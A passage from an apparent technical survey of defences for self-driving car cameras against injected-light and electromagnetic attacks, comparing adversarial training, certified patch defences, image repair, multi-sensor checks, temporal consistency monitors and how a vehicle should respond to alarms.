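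## Training recognition models on attacked images and repairing frames

A detector that marks a frame as tampered leaves the car without a picture it can trust, even if the alarm is false. Some researchers would rather have recognition software that gives the right answer despite false light in the picture, without having to decide whether the frame is genuine.

Developers can train the recognition model to resist false light, or they can add a program that repairs each picture before it reaches the model. Nearly all the evidence for either method comes from pictures that researchers altered on a computer. One training study used real light, but on a robot arm rather than a car.

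### Adding attacked images to the training data

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images with their correct labels. In its strict form, the developer adjusts the model to minimise

average over training images of (the largest loss that any allowed attack can cause)

where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each image, the developer searches for the most damaging stripe or tint and then trains the model to answer correctly anyway. This search is slow, so many developers use randomly chosen attacks instead.

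Guo and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a defence against GhostStripe, but warn that it requires a lot of data and may make recognition worse when there is no attack. Software could generate some of that data by adding colour to a band of rows in an image, capping each value at 255 and setting the band's width with the rows-touched formula. Measuring any loss of accuracy requires testing the trained model on clean images as well as attacked ones, which few studies have done.

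*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* both trained recognition models on attacked images and repaired frames, using photographs of German traffic signs with simulated infrared patterns. It also tested two simple filters that smooth the image before recognition.

| Defence | Clean signs read correctly | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.76% | 95.16% |
| Adversarial training | 98.67% | 62.89% |
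| Smoothing over neighbouring pixels | 96.56% | 61.77% |
| Smoothing over a larger region | 95.35% | 67.72% |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean signs by almost nothing, so the second problem that concerned Guo and colleagues did not occur here. But nearly two thirds of the attacks still worked. Smoothing over neighbouring pixels gave about the same protection without retraining, but made the model misread another 2.2% of clean signs.

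In *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) trained object detectors on images with the coloured strips that electromagnetic injection causes. Their software imitates the attack by deleting rows from a raw image. They trained on 70% of 1,000 everyday photographs and tested on the rest. As a control, they trained each detector on the same photographs without strips. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. A predicted box here counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

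| Detector | Clean images, original model | Attacked images, original model | Attacked images, after training on clean ones | Attacked images, after training on attacked ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| YOLOX | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

DETR regained a little under half of what it had lost. Faster R-CNN improved by 0.05, but training on clean photographs also improved it by 0.03, so the strips contributed little. The researchers did not test the attack-trained detectors on clean images, so it is unknown whether they perform worse in normal driving. The test attacks were simulated, so it is also unknown whether the gains carry over to real interference.

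### When a model learns to ignore colour

Training on randomly tinted images can seriously impair traffic-light recognition, because the model may learn to ignore colour. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found this problem in a robot arm controlled by a neural network. The robot had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, sometimes under a coloured spotlight meant to confuse it.

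| Training images | Success in normal light | Success under the spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Random changes, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Random changes, but hue kept fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% |

After training with random hues, the robot succeeded in normal light about as often as if it had guessed which ball to take, and in 90% of its failures it grasped a ball of the wrong colour. In separate simulated tasks that did not depend on colour, a model trained this way succeeded as often on greyscale images as on colour ones, so a developer who tested only such tasks would have thought the defence worked.

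Keeping the hue fixed while varying brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness solved the problem for this model. A second model improved from 18.8% to 55.0% under the spotlight, but only from 47.5% to 51.3% in normal light. The spotlight lit the whole workspace and stayed constant during each test, so these results provide little evidence about a stripe covering only part of a picture.

A traffic-light classifier can use lamp position as well as colour, because red is normally at the top of a vertical signal. A model trained on images with stripes of every colour would probably rely more on which lamp is lit. That could help against a green stripe over a red lamp, since the top lamp would usually still be the brightest. It would fail against a laser that makes the green lamp appear to be on, and the model would need separate training for horizontal signals. Developers could check whether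 the model has come to rely more on position by swapping the lamp colours in test images and seeing whether its answers change.

### Certified defences against patches

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks the developer did not try. With a certified defence, however, designers can prove for some images that no patch up to a certain size can change the model's answer, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is.

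PatchCleanser, a well-known example, covers parts of the image with masks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, used 36 overlapping square masks, arranged so that at least one always hides the whole patch. The method works as follows:

1. The classifier reads the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the answers agree, the software accepts that answer.
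2. If they disagree, the software takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask to it in turn. It accepts the minority answer if it never changes.
3. If no minority answer passes, the software accepts the majority answer.

Suppose the classifier reads the clean sign correctly under every possible pair of masks. On the attacked sign, it then gives the right answer whenever the first mask hides the patch, whatever second mask the software adds. A wrong minority answer fails the test when the second mask hides the patch. The final answer is therefore always right, and the image counts as certified.

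Traffic signs rarely meet this condition because a mask can hide the digits or symbol that identifies the sign. With ordinary training, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% of signs with a small network and 4.8% with a larger one. They could certify none of the 651 speed-limit signs with the small network, since 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same without their digits. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a 50 km/h sign that the software reads correctly when unmasked but reads as 100 under certain masks.

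Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on masked signs, which raised the certified share to 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defence, the larger network read 93.7% of clean signs correctly, compared with 99.2% for the normally trained network without it. When they added patches by computer, the defended network read 85.7% of signs correctly. These patches were designed to fool the undefended network, so an attacker who adapts to the defence might do better on the signs that are not certified.

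The guarantee covers a single square patch that takes up 2.4% of the image. It applies only to images whose correct label is known, so a car cannot determine whether a sign is one of the certified 60%. In the worst case, the defence runs the classifier 666 times per image, or about 20,000 times a second for one sign at 30 frames per second.

Sato and colleagues found that a leading certified defence gave wrong certifications in at least 33.5% of cases under their infrared laser attack. *Targeted Physical Evasion* notes, citing their paper, that masking a speed sign makes the limit ambiguous. The size of the infrared patch is probably another problem, because it covered 7 to 17% of the sign. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, a 13-by-13-pixel patch covers about 17%. With the same spacing as before, each mask would need to be 17 by 17 pixels, and two of them could hide 56% of the image.

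Flickering LEDs and the film-projected infrared patterns in *Targeted Physical Evasion* can affect the whole sign, and a colour stripe can cover a traffic light. A mask large enough to hide any of these attacks would also hide the sign or traffic light, so a patch certificate is useful mainly against stickers and small spots of light.

### Repairing stripes and signs

A repair program tries to recover the original picture before recognition begins. This is easier for some kinds of damage than for others.

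Most of the image data survives electromagnetic injection. Each coloured strip begins at one lost row and ends at another, and the data in between is intact. Given the positions of the missing rows, software could shift the others back and recover their true colours.

*Anti-ESIA* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler repair, which replaced each missing pixel with the median of the 3-by-3 block around it. The test used 495 ordinary photographs with simulated damage. The strips caused about 74% of the fall in recognition accuracy, and the missing pixels caused the rest. The repair restored some accuracy after moderate damage, but helped less as more rows went missing.

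Researchers who simulate an attack know which rows they removed, but a camera does not normally report which rows are missing. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues compared real attacked images with clean images of the same still scene to find the missing rows, but a moving car has no such clean images. A practical repair would need a camera that numbers its rows or software that can find the edges of the strips.

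Stripes from flickering LEDs are harder to remove because the false light mixes with the true light in each pixel. Even so, Guo and colleagues' model of the attack suggests how a repair could work. It treats each pixel as

recorded value = value in ordinary light + value in full LED light × stripe strength in that row

Within each colour channel, the stripe has the same strength across a row, so each row of a sign 200 pixels wide gives 200 measurements from which to estimate one value. White areas are especially useful because they should be about equally bright in all three channels. A network could learn to estimate the stripe this way and subtract it, but no one appears to have published a test of this against GhostStripe.

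In *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Cao, Yuan and colleagues built SafeSign, a more general repair network that combines several pictures of a sign into one repaired picture for the existing recognition software. They tested it on signs with computer-generated infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected patterns. Repair raised the average accuracy of three recognition models on these signs from about 40% to 94.7%, and changed accuracy on clean signs by less than 0.5%. Adversarial training on all four attacks did 13.8% worse than SafeSign on average.

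The test probably made the repair too easy. SafeSign needed about six pictures for its best results, and Cao and colleagues chose them at random from images of the same type of sign, so a part hidden in one picture could be visible in another. In a real attack, a fixed spot would cover the same part of the sign in every frame, and six frames would add much less information.

SafeSign's training also rewarded the network when the recognition model gave the right label, whether or not the repaired picture matched the original. The network could earn this reward by drawing a typical sign of the type it estimated to be most likely.

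### Removing laser glare

Software alone cannot prevent a laser from saturating the sensor, but optics can reduce the light's peak before it gets there. Peng, Gemar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through Flare*, combined an optical mask with a repair network in a system called NeuSee. The mask is a thin transparent plate with a microscopic relief, placed where light enters the lens. It delays light by an amount that depends on the relief's height and the light's wavelength:

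phase delay = 2π × height × difference in refractive index / wavelength

These delays spread the laser's bright point into a wider, dimmer pattern. They also blur the rest of the scene, which the network then has to sharpen. Because the delay depends on wavelength, the simulation modelled 31 bands of visible light instead of just red, green and blue.

Peng and colleagues trained the system in two stages on 100,000 images:

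1. They trained the mask and the repair network together. The mask had to weaken the laser while letting through as much of the scene's light as possible.
2. They kept the mask fixed and trained only the network, comparing its repaired pictures with the originals.

In both stages, a second network tried to tell repaired pictures from real ones, which pushed the repair network towards realistic results.

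The test used 1,000 scenes, each without a laser and with six laser strengths, up to a million times the sensor's saturation level. Across these tests, the average pixel difference between the repaired and original images was 10.1% lower than with an earlier mask design. The paper gives two figures for how much more the new mask weakens the laser, 5 times in the text and 100 times in a caption.

All of these results come from simulation, and none from driving scenes. The simulated exposures averaged a tenth of a second, 25 times as long as the 4-millisecond exposure in the earlier examples. Peng and colleagues tested NeuSee on removing the glare of a steady laser, but not on colour stripes. The mask might even help an attacker who wants to create a stripe, because it spreads the laser's light over more of the picture.

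The average pixel difference is also a poor measure for traffic lights. A lamp that covers 20 pixels of a 256-by-256 image makes up only 0.03% of it, so a network could give the lamp the wrong colour with almost no effect on the score.

### What a saturated pixel can still reveal

A repair can recover the right colour only if some trace of it remains. Suppose a red lamp has red, green and blue values of 230, 60 and 40, and a yellow lamp has values of 230, 190 and 40. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds green light.

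| Green light added | Red lamp becomes | Yellow lamp becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 230, 110, 40 | 230, 240, 40 |
| 195 | 230, 255, 40 | 230, 255, 40 |

In the first case, a program given the strength of the stripe can subtract 50 and recover both colours exactly. In the second, the yellow lamp's green value should be 385, but the camera caps it at 255. The two lamps now look identical in the image, so knowing the strength of the stripe no longer helps. If the light is strong enough to push all three values to 255, that pixel no longer shows whether the lamp was red, yellow or green. Adversarial training has the same limit, because a model must produce the same output for identical images.

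Some evidence may survive elsewhere, because a narrow stripe can leave a few rows of the lamp untouched and the glow around the lamp may be too dim to saturate. A value of 255 in the finished picture can also come from a raw value that was still below the sensor's limit, so a repair program should work on the raw data where possible. Raw data cannot help once the pixel itself is full. In Peng and colleagues' model, a pixel holds at most 25,500 electrons, so it records the same value whether the light would have produced 30,000 or 3 million.

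A network can still fill such an area with a plausible colour based on its training images. That is usually good enough for a patch of sky, but at a traffic light the wrong colour could turn an unreadable lamp into a clear green one, and nothing in the image would then lead the classifier to report uncertainty. A safer repair program would also mark the pixels it had filled in, so that the classifier could report "uncertain" when they cover the lamp.

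## Checking the camera against other sensors, maps and earlier frames

When injected light has destroyed a lamp's colour in one image, a second camera or an earlier frame from the same camera may still show it correctly. The car can also compare the camera's result with lidar, radar, a stored map or a radio message from the signal. To go unnoticed, an attacker then has to make two sources wrong in the same way at the same time. How hard that is depends on whether the other source measures the same thing and whether the same false light can reach it.

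### Several cameras

Guo and colleagues argue that an attack designed for one camera will usually fail on another with a different focal length, exposure, sensor size or height. They tested GhostStripe on only one vehicle camera, but geometry supports their claim for colour stripes. Suppose two cameras point straight ahead at a traffic light 50 metres away and 4 metres higher than their lenses. In the image from a wide-angle camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the light appears 1,000 × 4 / 50 = 80 rows above the centre. With a telephoto focal length of 4,000 pixels, it appears 320 rows above the centre. If the cameras start their frames together and have the same row interval, a pulse leaves a stripe at the same height in both images. A stripe centred on the light in one image is therefore 240 rows from the light in the other.

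An adaptive attacker could add a second stripe for the second camera. Each image would then contain two stripes, which are more likely than one to disturb the detection of other objects or set off a stripe detector. The light would also have to reach both lenses, which is fairly easy if they sit side by side behind the windscreen. Mounting the second camera elsewhere on the car therefore gives better protection.

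A second camera helps much less when the false light is in the scene itself. A laser shone into an incandescent traffic light makes the lamp look lit to every camera that can see it. A second camera would be useful against an infrared patch on a sign if it had an infrared filter.

The software also has to compare the two cameras, and not all software does. Guo and colleagues point out that Apollo reads traffic lights from its telephoto camera first and keeps the wide-angle camera as a backup, so an attacker can concentrate on the telephoto. This kind of backup helps when the main camera produces no result, but a successful spoof produces a confident wrong result, so nothing prompts the software to use the backup.

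Comparing the two cameras at all times would close that gap only at short range. At 50 metres, a lamp that covers 24 pixels in the telephoto image above covers only 6 in the wide-angle one, so the wide-angle camera may be unable to read the colour until the car is much closer.

Köhler and colleagues say that adding cameras for security quickly raises manufacturing costs for little improvement, and that software cannot easily determine which of two disagreeing sensors to distrust. A third camera helps identify the faulty one only if the attack has reached no more than one of the three. Ordinary errors also cause disagreement. If each of two cameras independently misreads 1% of frames, they disagree in about 2% of frames, or roughly once every 1.7 seconds at 30 frames per second. The software therefore has to wait to see whether a disagreement lasts.

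When cameras disagree about a traffic light, the car does not always need to know which one is wrong. Reporting the light as uncertain is enough to keep it from treating a false green as real.

*AD²* (2026) proposes a classifier that learns how images from left, centre and right cameras with overlapping views normally agree with each other and with earlier frames, then checks for inconsistencies. The attacks it covers include electromagnetic injection. Radio interference can reach several cameras at once, so agreement between cameras is weaker evidence against that attack than against a laser aimed at one lens.

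### Lidar, radar and maps

Lidar and radar can confirm that an object is there and measure its distance and speed. They are most useful against stripes that hide objects. If the camera loses sight of the car in front, lidar still receives reflections from it. Neither sensor measures colour, so a car with excellent lidar can still accept a false green signal.

Combining sensors also requires accurate timing. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a delay of that length between camera and lidar can make the same object appear in different positions.

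Attackers can also deceive lidar by sending it false laser returns. *ADoPT* (2023) describes a defence that checks whether lidar points are consistent over time. It checks the raw points because detection software can lose small objects, such as pedestrians and cyclists, before any check takes place. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) attacks perception that combines the two sensors, using what Guo and colleagues describe as a 3D-printed object designed to escape detection. That attacker controls an object that both sensors observe, whereas light injected into a camera does not change the lidar reading. Combining the sensors is therefore a stronger defence against the attacks considered here than that result might suggest.

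A detailed road map can store the position of each traffic light and the position and meaning of each sign. If GhostStripe makes a stop sign look like a "priority road" sign, the map still lists a stop sign. Guo and colleagues mention this defence but doubt that it is practical, because labelling every sign and keeping the labels current are slow and expensive. Maps may also omit rural areas and temporary signs for construction or special events. If a genuine temporary speed limit is missing from the map, it produces the same conflict between camera and map as a spoofed one.

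A simpler check uses the sign's shape. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues describe earlier work that compares a sign's colour, text and shape with the software's label. Checking the shape should catch a swap between a stop sign, which has eight sides, and a priority-road sign, which is a diamond. It would miss a 30 km/h sign misread as 80, because both are round.

A map helps much less with traffic lights. It can reveal a missing signal, but not whether a signal is currently red.

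### Messages from the traffic light

A traffic light could broadcast its state by radio, and a green stripe on the camera image would not affect that message. Kühr and colleagues found in *SoK* that researchers had already combined cameras with maps but had hardly explored the security benefit of adding digital signalling units. No test covered here measures how many spoofed lights such messages would help detect.

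Messages from traffic signals would also need protection. A digital signature lets the car check who sent a message, and a timestamp lets it reject a green message that an attacker recorded earlier and replays during the next red. The car also has to match each message to the right lane, since one junction can show green for turning traffic and red for everyone else. Neither a signature nor a timestamp helps if someone takes over the signal's transmitter. They could then send a properly signed false green to every car at the junction, whereas a laser usually fools one car at a time.

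Jamming the radio is simpler than forging a message. If the car relies on its camera when the radio is jammed, the spoof can still work, although the attacker needs a jammer as well as a laser. A map of which junctions transmit would help, because the car could treat a missing signal at one of them as a warning.

Some roadside equipment might also send cars a list of objects that its own cameras have detected, but an attacker could alter the images used to make that list. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes an attack that removed chosen objects from roadside camera images in near real time and kept the result consistent from frame to frame. Existing forensic software did not reliably detect the changes. A message about the signal's colour sent directly from the signal controller avoids this particular problem.

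### Votes and impossible sequences

Earlier frames require no extra equipment, because the camera has already taken them. The simplest way to use them is by voting. The software looks at, say, the last 15 frames (half a second at 30 frames per second) and accepts the colour that appears most often.

A majority vote across frames works well against occasional errors. On the most vulnerable camera in the tests by Yan and colleagues, 30% of red lights appeared green. If each frame independently had that chance of error, green would win a 15-frame vote only 5% of the time. Against a steadier attack, the vote does harm. GhostStripe's targeted version produced the chosen sign in 83.2% of frames in its road test. At that rate, the false sign would win more than 99% of votes, and the correct readings would be discarded.

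Real frames are not independent either, so long runs of errors are more common than this calculation implies unless the sensor starts each frame at a random row.

Trackers already contain a similar filter. According to *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a tracker deletes an object only after it has gone undetected for a set number of frames, so a brief detection failure does no harm. The paper's detector likewise ignores attacks shorter than that. This reduces false alarms but delays the alarm until the attack has lasted long enough to affect the tracker.

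Software can also look for sequences that should never occur. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one monitor that flags objects that keep appearing and disappearing, and another that turns highway code rules into logical statements. For a traffic light, one such rule would be that green does not change to red without yellow in between.

That rule catches a false red on a green light more easily than the more dangerous false green on a red one. In the United States, signals normally change straight from red to green, so a false green looks like a normal change when the attack starts. British signals show red and amber together before green, so a direct change would be suspicious there.

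The false green may still be detectable because the attack can fail in some frames. If it succeeds in 95% of frames, independently of one another, the chance that it succeeds in all 30 frames of a second is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. In the other 79% of cases, the light seems to jump from green to red and back. A vote across frames would remove those jumps, so the software should check the sequence before taking the vote. The check would also have to tolerate frames in which flicker makes an LED signal look dark.

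### Remembering a sign

Commercial cars often keep showing a speed limit on the dashboard after the sign has gone out of view. Whether this memory helps the attacker depends on the attack and on when the software stores a sign.

Suppose a sign stays in view for three seconds, or 90 frames, and an attacker can hide it in 95% of them. If the software stores the sign after one correct reading, the attack has to succeed in all 90 frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of that is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. If the software requires five correct readings in a row, the attacker will almost always succeed, because the attack is very unlikely to fail in five consecutive frames.

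Memory helps an attacker who spoofs a sign rather than hiding one, because the software can keep the wrong speed limit after the attacker switches off the light. Requiring several matching readings makes spoofing harder, but it also makes an attack that hides a real sign more likely to succeed. Guo and colleagues add that readings taken close to the sign may matter most, because newer results can overwrite older ones. That favours GhostStripe, whose stripes are clearest on a sign that looks large in the image.

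### Objects that do not move like their labels

Another kind of detector compares the label the software gives an object with how the object behaves. PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues published in 2023, is the one other researchers have tested most. For each object, the tracker records a series of boxes, each with a position, height and width. A small neural network classifies the object from these boxes alone. If the result differs from the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

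People usually have tall, narrow bounding boxes near the edge of the image, while a car ahead has a wide box near the centre. If an object labelled "person" stays in the centre while the car carrying the camera drives at 40 miles per hour, the object is probably a vehicle.

In tests on recorded driving, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of attacks by people who didn't know about it, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The detection rate fell to 85.6% when an attacker adapted to the defence by also changing the shape of the boxes around detected objects. In a simulator, adding the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object raised the detection rate to 99%. Speed helps because an attacker who can make a car's box tall and narrow still cannot easily make a pedestrian appear to move as fast as traffic.

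Man and colleagues also drove behind a vehicle with a screen mounted on its back, and used a projector in some runs. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses occurred at 2 miles per hour, a believable speed for a pedestrian.

The 5% false alarm rate applies to each tracked object's sequence of boxes. On a busy street with ten tracked objects and independent errors, the detector would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The training data came from the United States, and Man and colleagues advise against using the detector in Britain without further training.

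Outside tests have been less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which an attack made cars look like pedestrians, and reported an F1 score of 0.781. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For comparison, 99% detection with 5% false alarms would give about 0.97 if half the sequences were attacks. The researchers were promoting a rival defence and found the test sequences hard to produce, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

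Two other results look worse for PercepGuard than they are:

- *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted boxes slightly to mislead the software's forecast of where a vehicle would go. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes.
- *FlyTrap* (2025) attacked camera systems that follow a chosen target, making them come too close. PercepGuard flagged 2.8% of cases, fewer than the 5% of ordinary tracks it is known to flag by mistake.

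PercepGuard was built to catch only objects given the wrong label, and neither attack relies on that. It also cannot detect a false green, because red and green lights have the same bounding box and are equally still.

Later detectors examine more detail. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks an object's component parts. Its developers report that an adaptive attacker needs perturbations 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on tracking. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested *PhySense*, which uses reasoning about several kinds of consistency, on datasets and in real driving. *VisionGuard* (2024) covers nine attacks in simulated and physical scenarios. Its developers can no longer supply the process that generated their simulated data because the simulator is no longer maintained, so they published saved sensor data instead.

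Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, use the geometry of the scene in place of learned patterns of movement:

1. The software finds distinctive points in each frame, such as corners and edges.
2. It works out their positions in three dimensions from the way they shift between frames.
3. From the car's own movement, it predicts where each point should appear next.
4. If an object's label changes while its points stay where the software predicted, it reports an attack.

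In a simulator running Apollo, the researchers changed the label of a stationary car from "car" to "bird" for 50 frames, and PhyScout detected the change in 56.5 milliseconds. Apollo takes 208 milliseconds to turn a detection into a driving command, so the warning would arrive before the command. PhyScout used about 8% of the capacity of an ordinary processor.

The simulated attacks altered Apollo's internal data directly. This kept the attack perfectly steady but left the camera image untouched, whereas a real stripe can erase some points and create others. The researchers also chose the alarm thresholds from the scenarios they had tested so as to cover every attack. The physical test used a small indoor vehicle moving at 1 metre per second and printed stop signs designed to escape detection. PhyScout flagged all of the altered signs and none of the ordinary ones.

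Traffic lights are a problem for this rule because a real signal changes its label when it turns green while its housing stays in place, and PhyScout treats that combination as the sign of an attack. Xu and colleagues list traffic lights among the possible targets, but their misclassification test used only the car. A carmaker would have to exempt lamp colours from the rule or accept false alarms at many junctions. The rule would also miss an attack that made the light look green from the moment the camera first detected it, because the label would not change.

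The geometry could still help, because the edges of a stripe can themselves produce distinctive points. If the stripe stays at one height in the image while the real scene moves, those points will not follow the predicted paths. GhostStripe would be harder to expose this way because its pattern follows the sign.

All these checks become weaker when an attack looks natural over time. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern on a vehicle changes in appearance as the camera's viewpoint moves. The resulting errors form a coherent path, pass through tracking and prediction, and lead to bad driving decisions. Injected light has not done this in the tests described so far, but consistency over time no longer proves that an observation is genuine.

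### One red light read as green

In the table's example, a car approaches a red light while a steady green stripe covers the light in its main camera's image, and the software reads the light as green.

| Check | What it reports | Does it expose the false green? |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera with a different lens | Probably red | Yes, if the software compares the cameras and the light is close enough |
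| Another signal for the same lane | Red, if it is at a different height in the image | Sometimes |
| Which lamp is lit | The top one | Yes, if the software reads each lamp separately |
| Lidar and radar | Any cars crossing ahead | Only if there is cross traffic |
| Map | A traffic light belongs here | No |
| Radio message | Red | Yes, if the message is genuine and current |
| Vote over half a second | Green | No |
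| Signal sequence | Red, then green | Only where another phase should come between |
| PercepGuard | An object standing still | No |

Checking one traffic signal against another gives limited protection when both hang side by side over the road. They appear at nearly the same height in the image, so one stripe of injected light can turn both green. A signal on a low pole at the roadside is a better check because it appears at a different height.

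Cross traffic is the only evidence in the table that also shows the immediate danger. If radar detects cars still driving across the junction, the green light is either false or unsafe to act on. But an empty junction is not evidence that the light is really green.

If the attacker instead shines a laser into the traffic light itself, the second camera sees the same false green. The real red lamp is still on, though, so a program that reads each lamp separately would find red and green lit together, which a working signal should not show. A classifier that has to choose one colour for the whole light discards that evidence. The radio message would still indicate red.

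Separate lamp readings and comparisons between existing cameras seem the best value of these checks, because both can run on hardware that many cars already have. No published study seems to have tested either against colour stripes.

### Weaknesses of stereo and thermal cameras

Each added sensor also gives an attacker another target. If the car accepts a green light only when two sources agree, an attacker has to fool both to spoof one, but can cause a disagreement by disturbing either. Redundancy can therefore make spoofing harder and denial of service easier, depending on how the vehicle responds to the disagreement.

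Stereo cameras show how this can happen. They use two lenses side by side and estimate distance from how far an object shifts between the two images:

distance = focal length × gap between lenses / shift

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. If the matching software is wrong by 4 pixels, the object seems to be 6.8 or 19 metres away, depending on the direction of the error. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that simple repeating patterns can cause such errors, and traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how manufacturers calibrate them. On one commercial camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

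In a real-world driving test, half a second of this attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In simulations, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. Leading existing defences did not stop it, so the researchers proposed one that uses the similarity scores from the matching process to find and suppress doubtful distance estimates.

Thermal cameras could make up for the night vision that a colour camera loses with an infrared filter. They detect differences in heat and, according to the University of Florida (2026), work in darkness, fog, smoke and rain.

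*The Heat Is On*, a paper presented at a security conference in February 2026, found weaknesses in three thermal cameras. One is in equalisation, the step that converts temperatures into brightness levels. In a scene that ranges from 10 to 35 °C, a linear scale with 256 levels gives a pedestrian 10 degrees warmer than the background a contrast of about 100 levels. If something at 300 °C comes into view, the same scale has to cover 290 degrees, and the pedestrian's contrast falls to about 9 levels. Real cameras use more elaborate scaling, but a hot object can still distort it. The other two weaknesses, in calibration and in the lens, can create false objects in the image.

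The equalisation flaw cut average precision by 50% for pedestrian detection and by 45% in models that combine thermal and visible images, so adding an ordinary camera did little to reduce the error. In *Not a Software Bug or Hack*, a news account of the study, Parker (2026) reports that some false images lasted for minutes after the heat source had gone. Parker also reports that, in the worst cases, attempts to create false obstacles succeeded 91% of the time and 100% of pedestrians were missed in certain tests at up to 40 km/h. Ordinary hot surfaces and machinery can cause some of the same faults without any attacker.

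The result for the combined models matters for any car that merges its sensor data early. A network that blends both images into one answer can carry a fault in either image into that answer, and it leaves no separate readings that would reveal the conflict. Software that keeps a separate result from each sensor can still compare them.

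## What the vehicle should do when an alarm goes off

When a detector flags a frame or two sensors disagree, the car has to respond, often within a second. If it stops, which looks like the safest choice, an attacker can stop traffic just by setting off the alarm.

Yan and colleagues list both dangers as attack goals. An attacker can cause a collision by making a car move when it should stop, or a "trap" by making it stop when it should move. A collision requires a false green, but a trap can be caused by making a green light look red, yellow or dark, or by keeping the software from finding it.

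### The case for stopping

One argument is that a car should stop at a traffic light when it can't trust its camera image, because stopping at a green light delays people but driving through a red one can kill someone.

Driving simulations by Köhler and colleagues show the danger of continuing to drive on tampered images. They ran an open driving platform called Pylot and overlaid colour stripes on the images from its wide-angle camera while a pedestrian or cyclist crossed the road ahead. The attack raised the share of runs in which the car hit the pedestrian from 5% to 67% with the SSD object detector and to 47% with Faster R-CNN. With a cyclist, it raised the failure rate from 15% to 65% with SSD and from 0% to 97% with Faster R-CNN. The car braked noticeably later under attack, so slowing down at an alarm would have given it more time. Pylot used lidar only to locate itself, so a car that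 also detects obstacles with lidar should do better.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program driverless cars to stop and ask for remote help when unsure.

### The case against stopping

Setting off an alarm is much easier than faking a colour. In Yan and colleagues' roadside tests, the attacker kept the laser on the lens far more often than they succeeded in faking a colour. If a detector picks up the laser whenever it reaches the lens, and the car stops at every alarm, the attacker's chance of stopping a car at a green light rises from 18% to nearly 90%. The attacker no longer needs to match the camera's frame rate or choose the right brightness, and the attack becomes more reliable as the detector improves.

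A sudden stop can also cause a crash. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a false change of colour made the car brake hard and stop in the middle of the intersection, where another car could have hit it from behind. They cite US figures in which rear-end crashes are the most common type of collision, ahead of crashes at intersections.

Supporters of stopping can point out that anyone can already halt a driverless car by standing in front of it. This argument is stronger for a single stop than for a campaign against a fleet, because a person in the road is visible and at risk, whereas an attacker could use a laser on one car after another from a distance, which was 40 to 80 metres in these tests.

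Both arguments assume that the alarm is real. Most alarms would probably be false, because attacks are rare and cameras take millions of pictures a day.

### How often false alarms would occur

The version of Köhler and colleagues' stripe detector with 10 false alarms had a false alarm rate of about 0.56% if half the test frames were clean. At 30 frames per second, that is one false alarm about every 6 seconds. The interval would be about 3 seconds if a quarter of the frames were clean, and about 9 seconds if three quarters were. None of these rates would be acceptable in a car that stops at every alarm.

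Even the version with no false alarms in the test could have a true rate of one every 20 seconds, or 180 per hour.

Waiting for several alarms in a row makes false alarms rare for a single camera, but they would still be frequent across a fleet. If the false alarm rate is 0.5% and errors are independent, the probability of three consecutive false alarms is 0.005³, or one in 8 million. One camera would produce such a run about once in 74 hours. With 829 cars on the road and one camera each, there would be one about every 5 minutes.

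In practice the errors are correlated, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. If a flickering lamp in a tunnel triggers a false alarm in one frame, it will probably trigger another in the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later. Köhler and colleagues took every tenth frame from their driving videos, so their test couldn't measure how often errors persist from one frame to the next.

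A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.5%, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, so that an average run lasts a third of a second. If p is the overall rate and c the chance of continuing, then

runs of at least n false alarms, per frame = p × (1 − c) × cⁿ⁻¹

With n = 3, a run occurs every 82 seconds instead of every 74 hours. The 90% is only an illustration, but a developer could measure the real figure from a few hours of ordinary, unbroken video.

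### How long the car can wait

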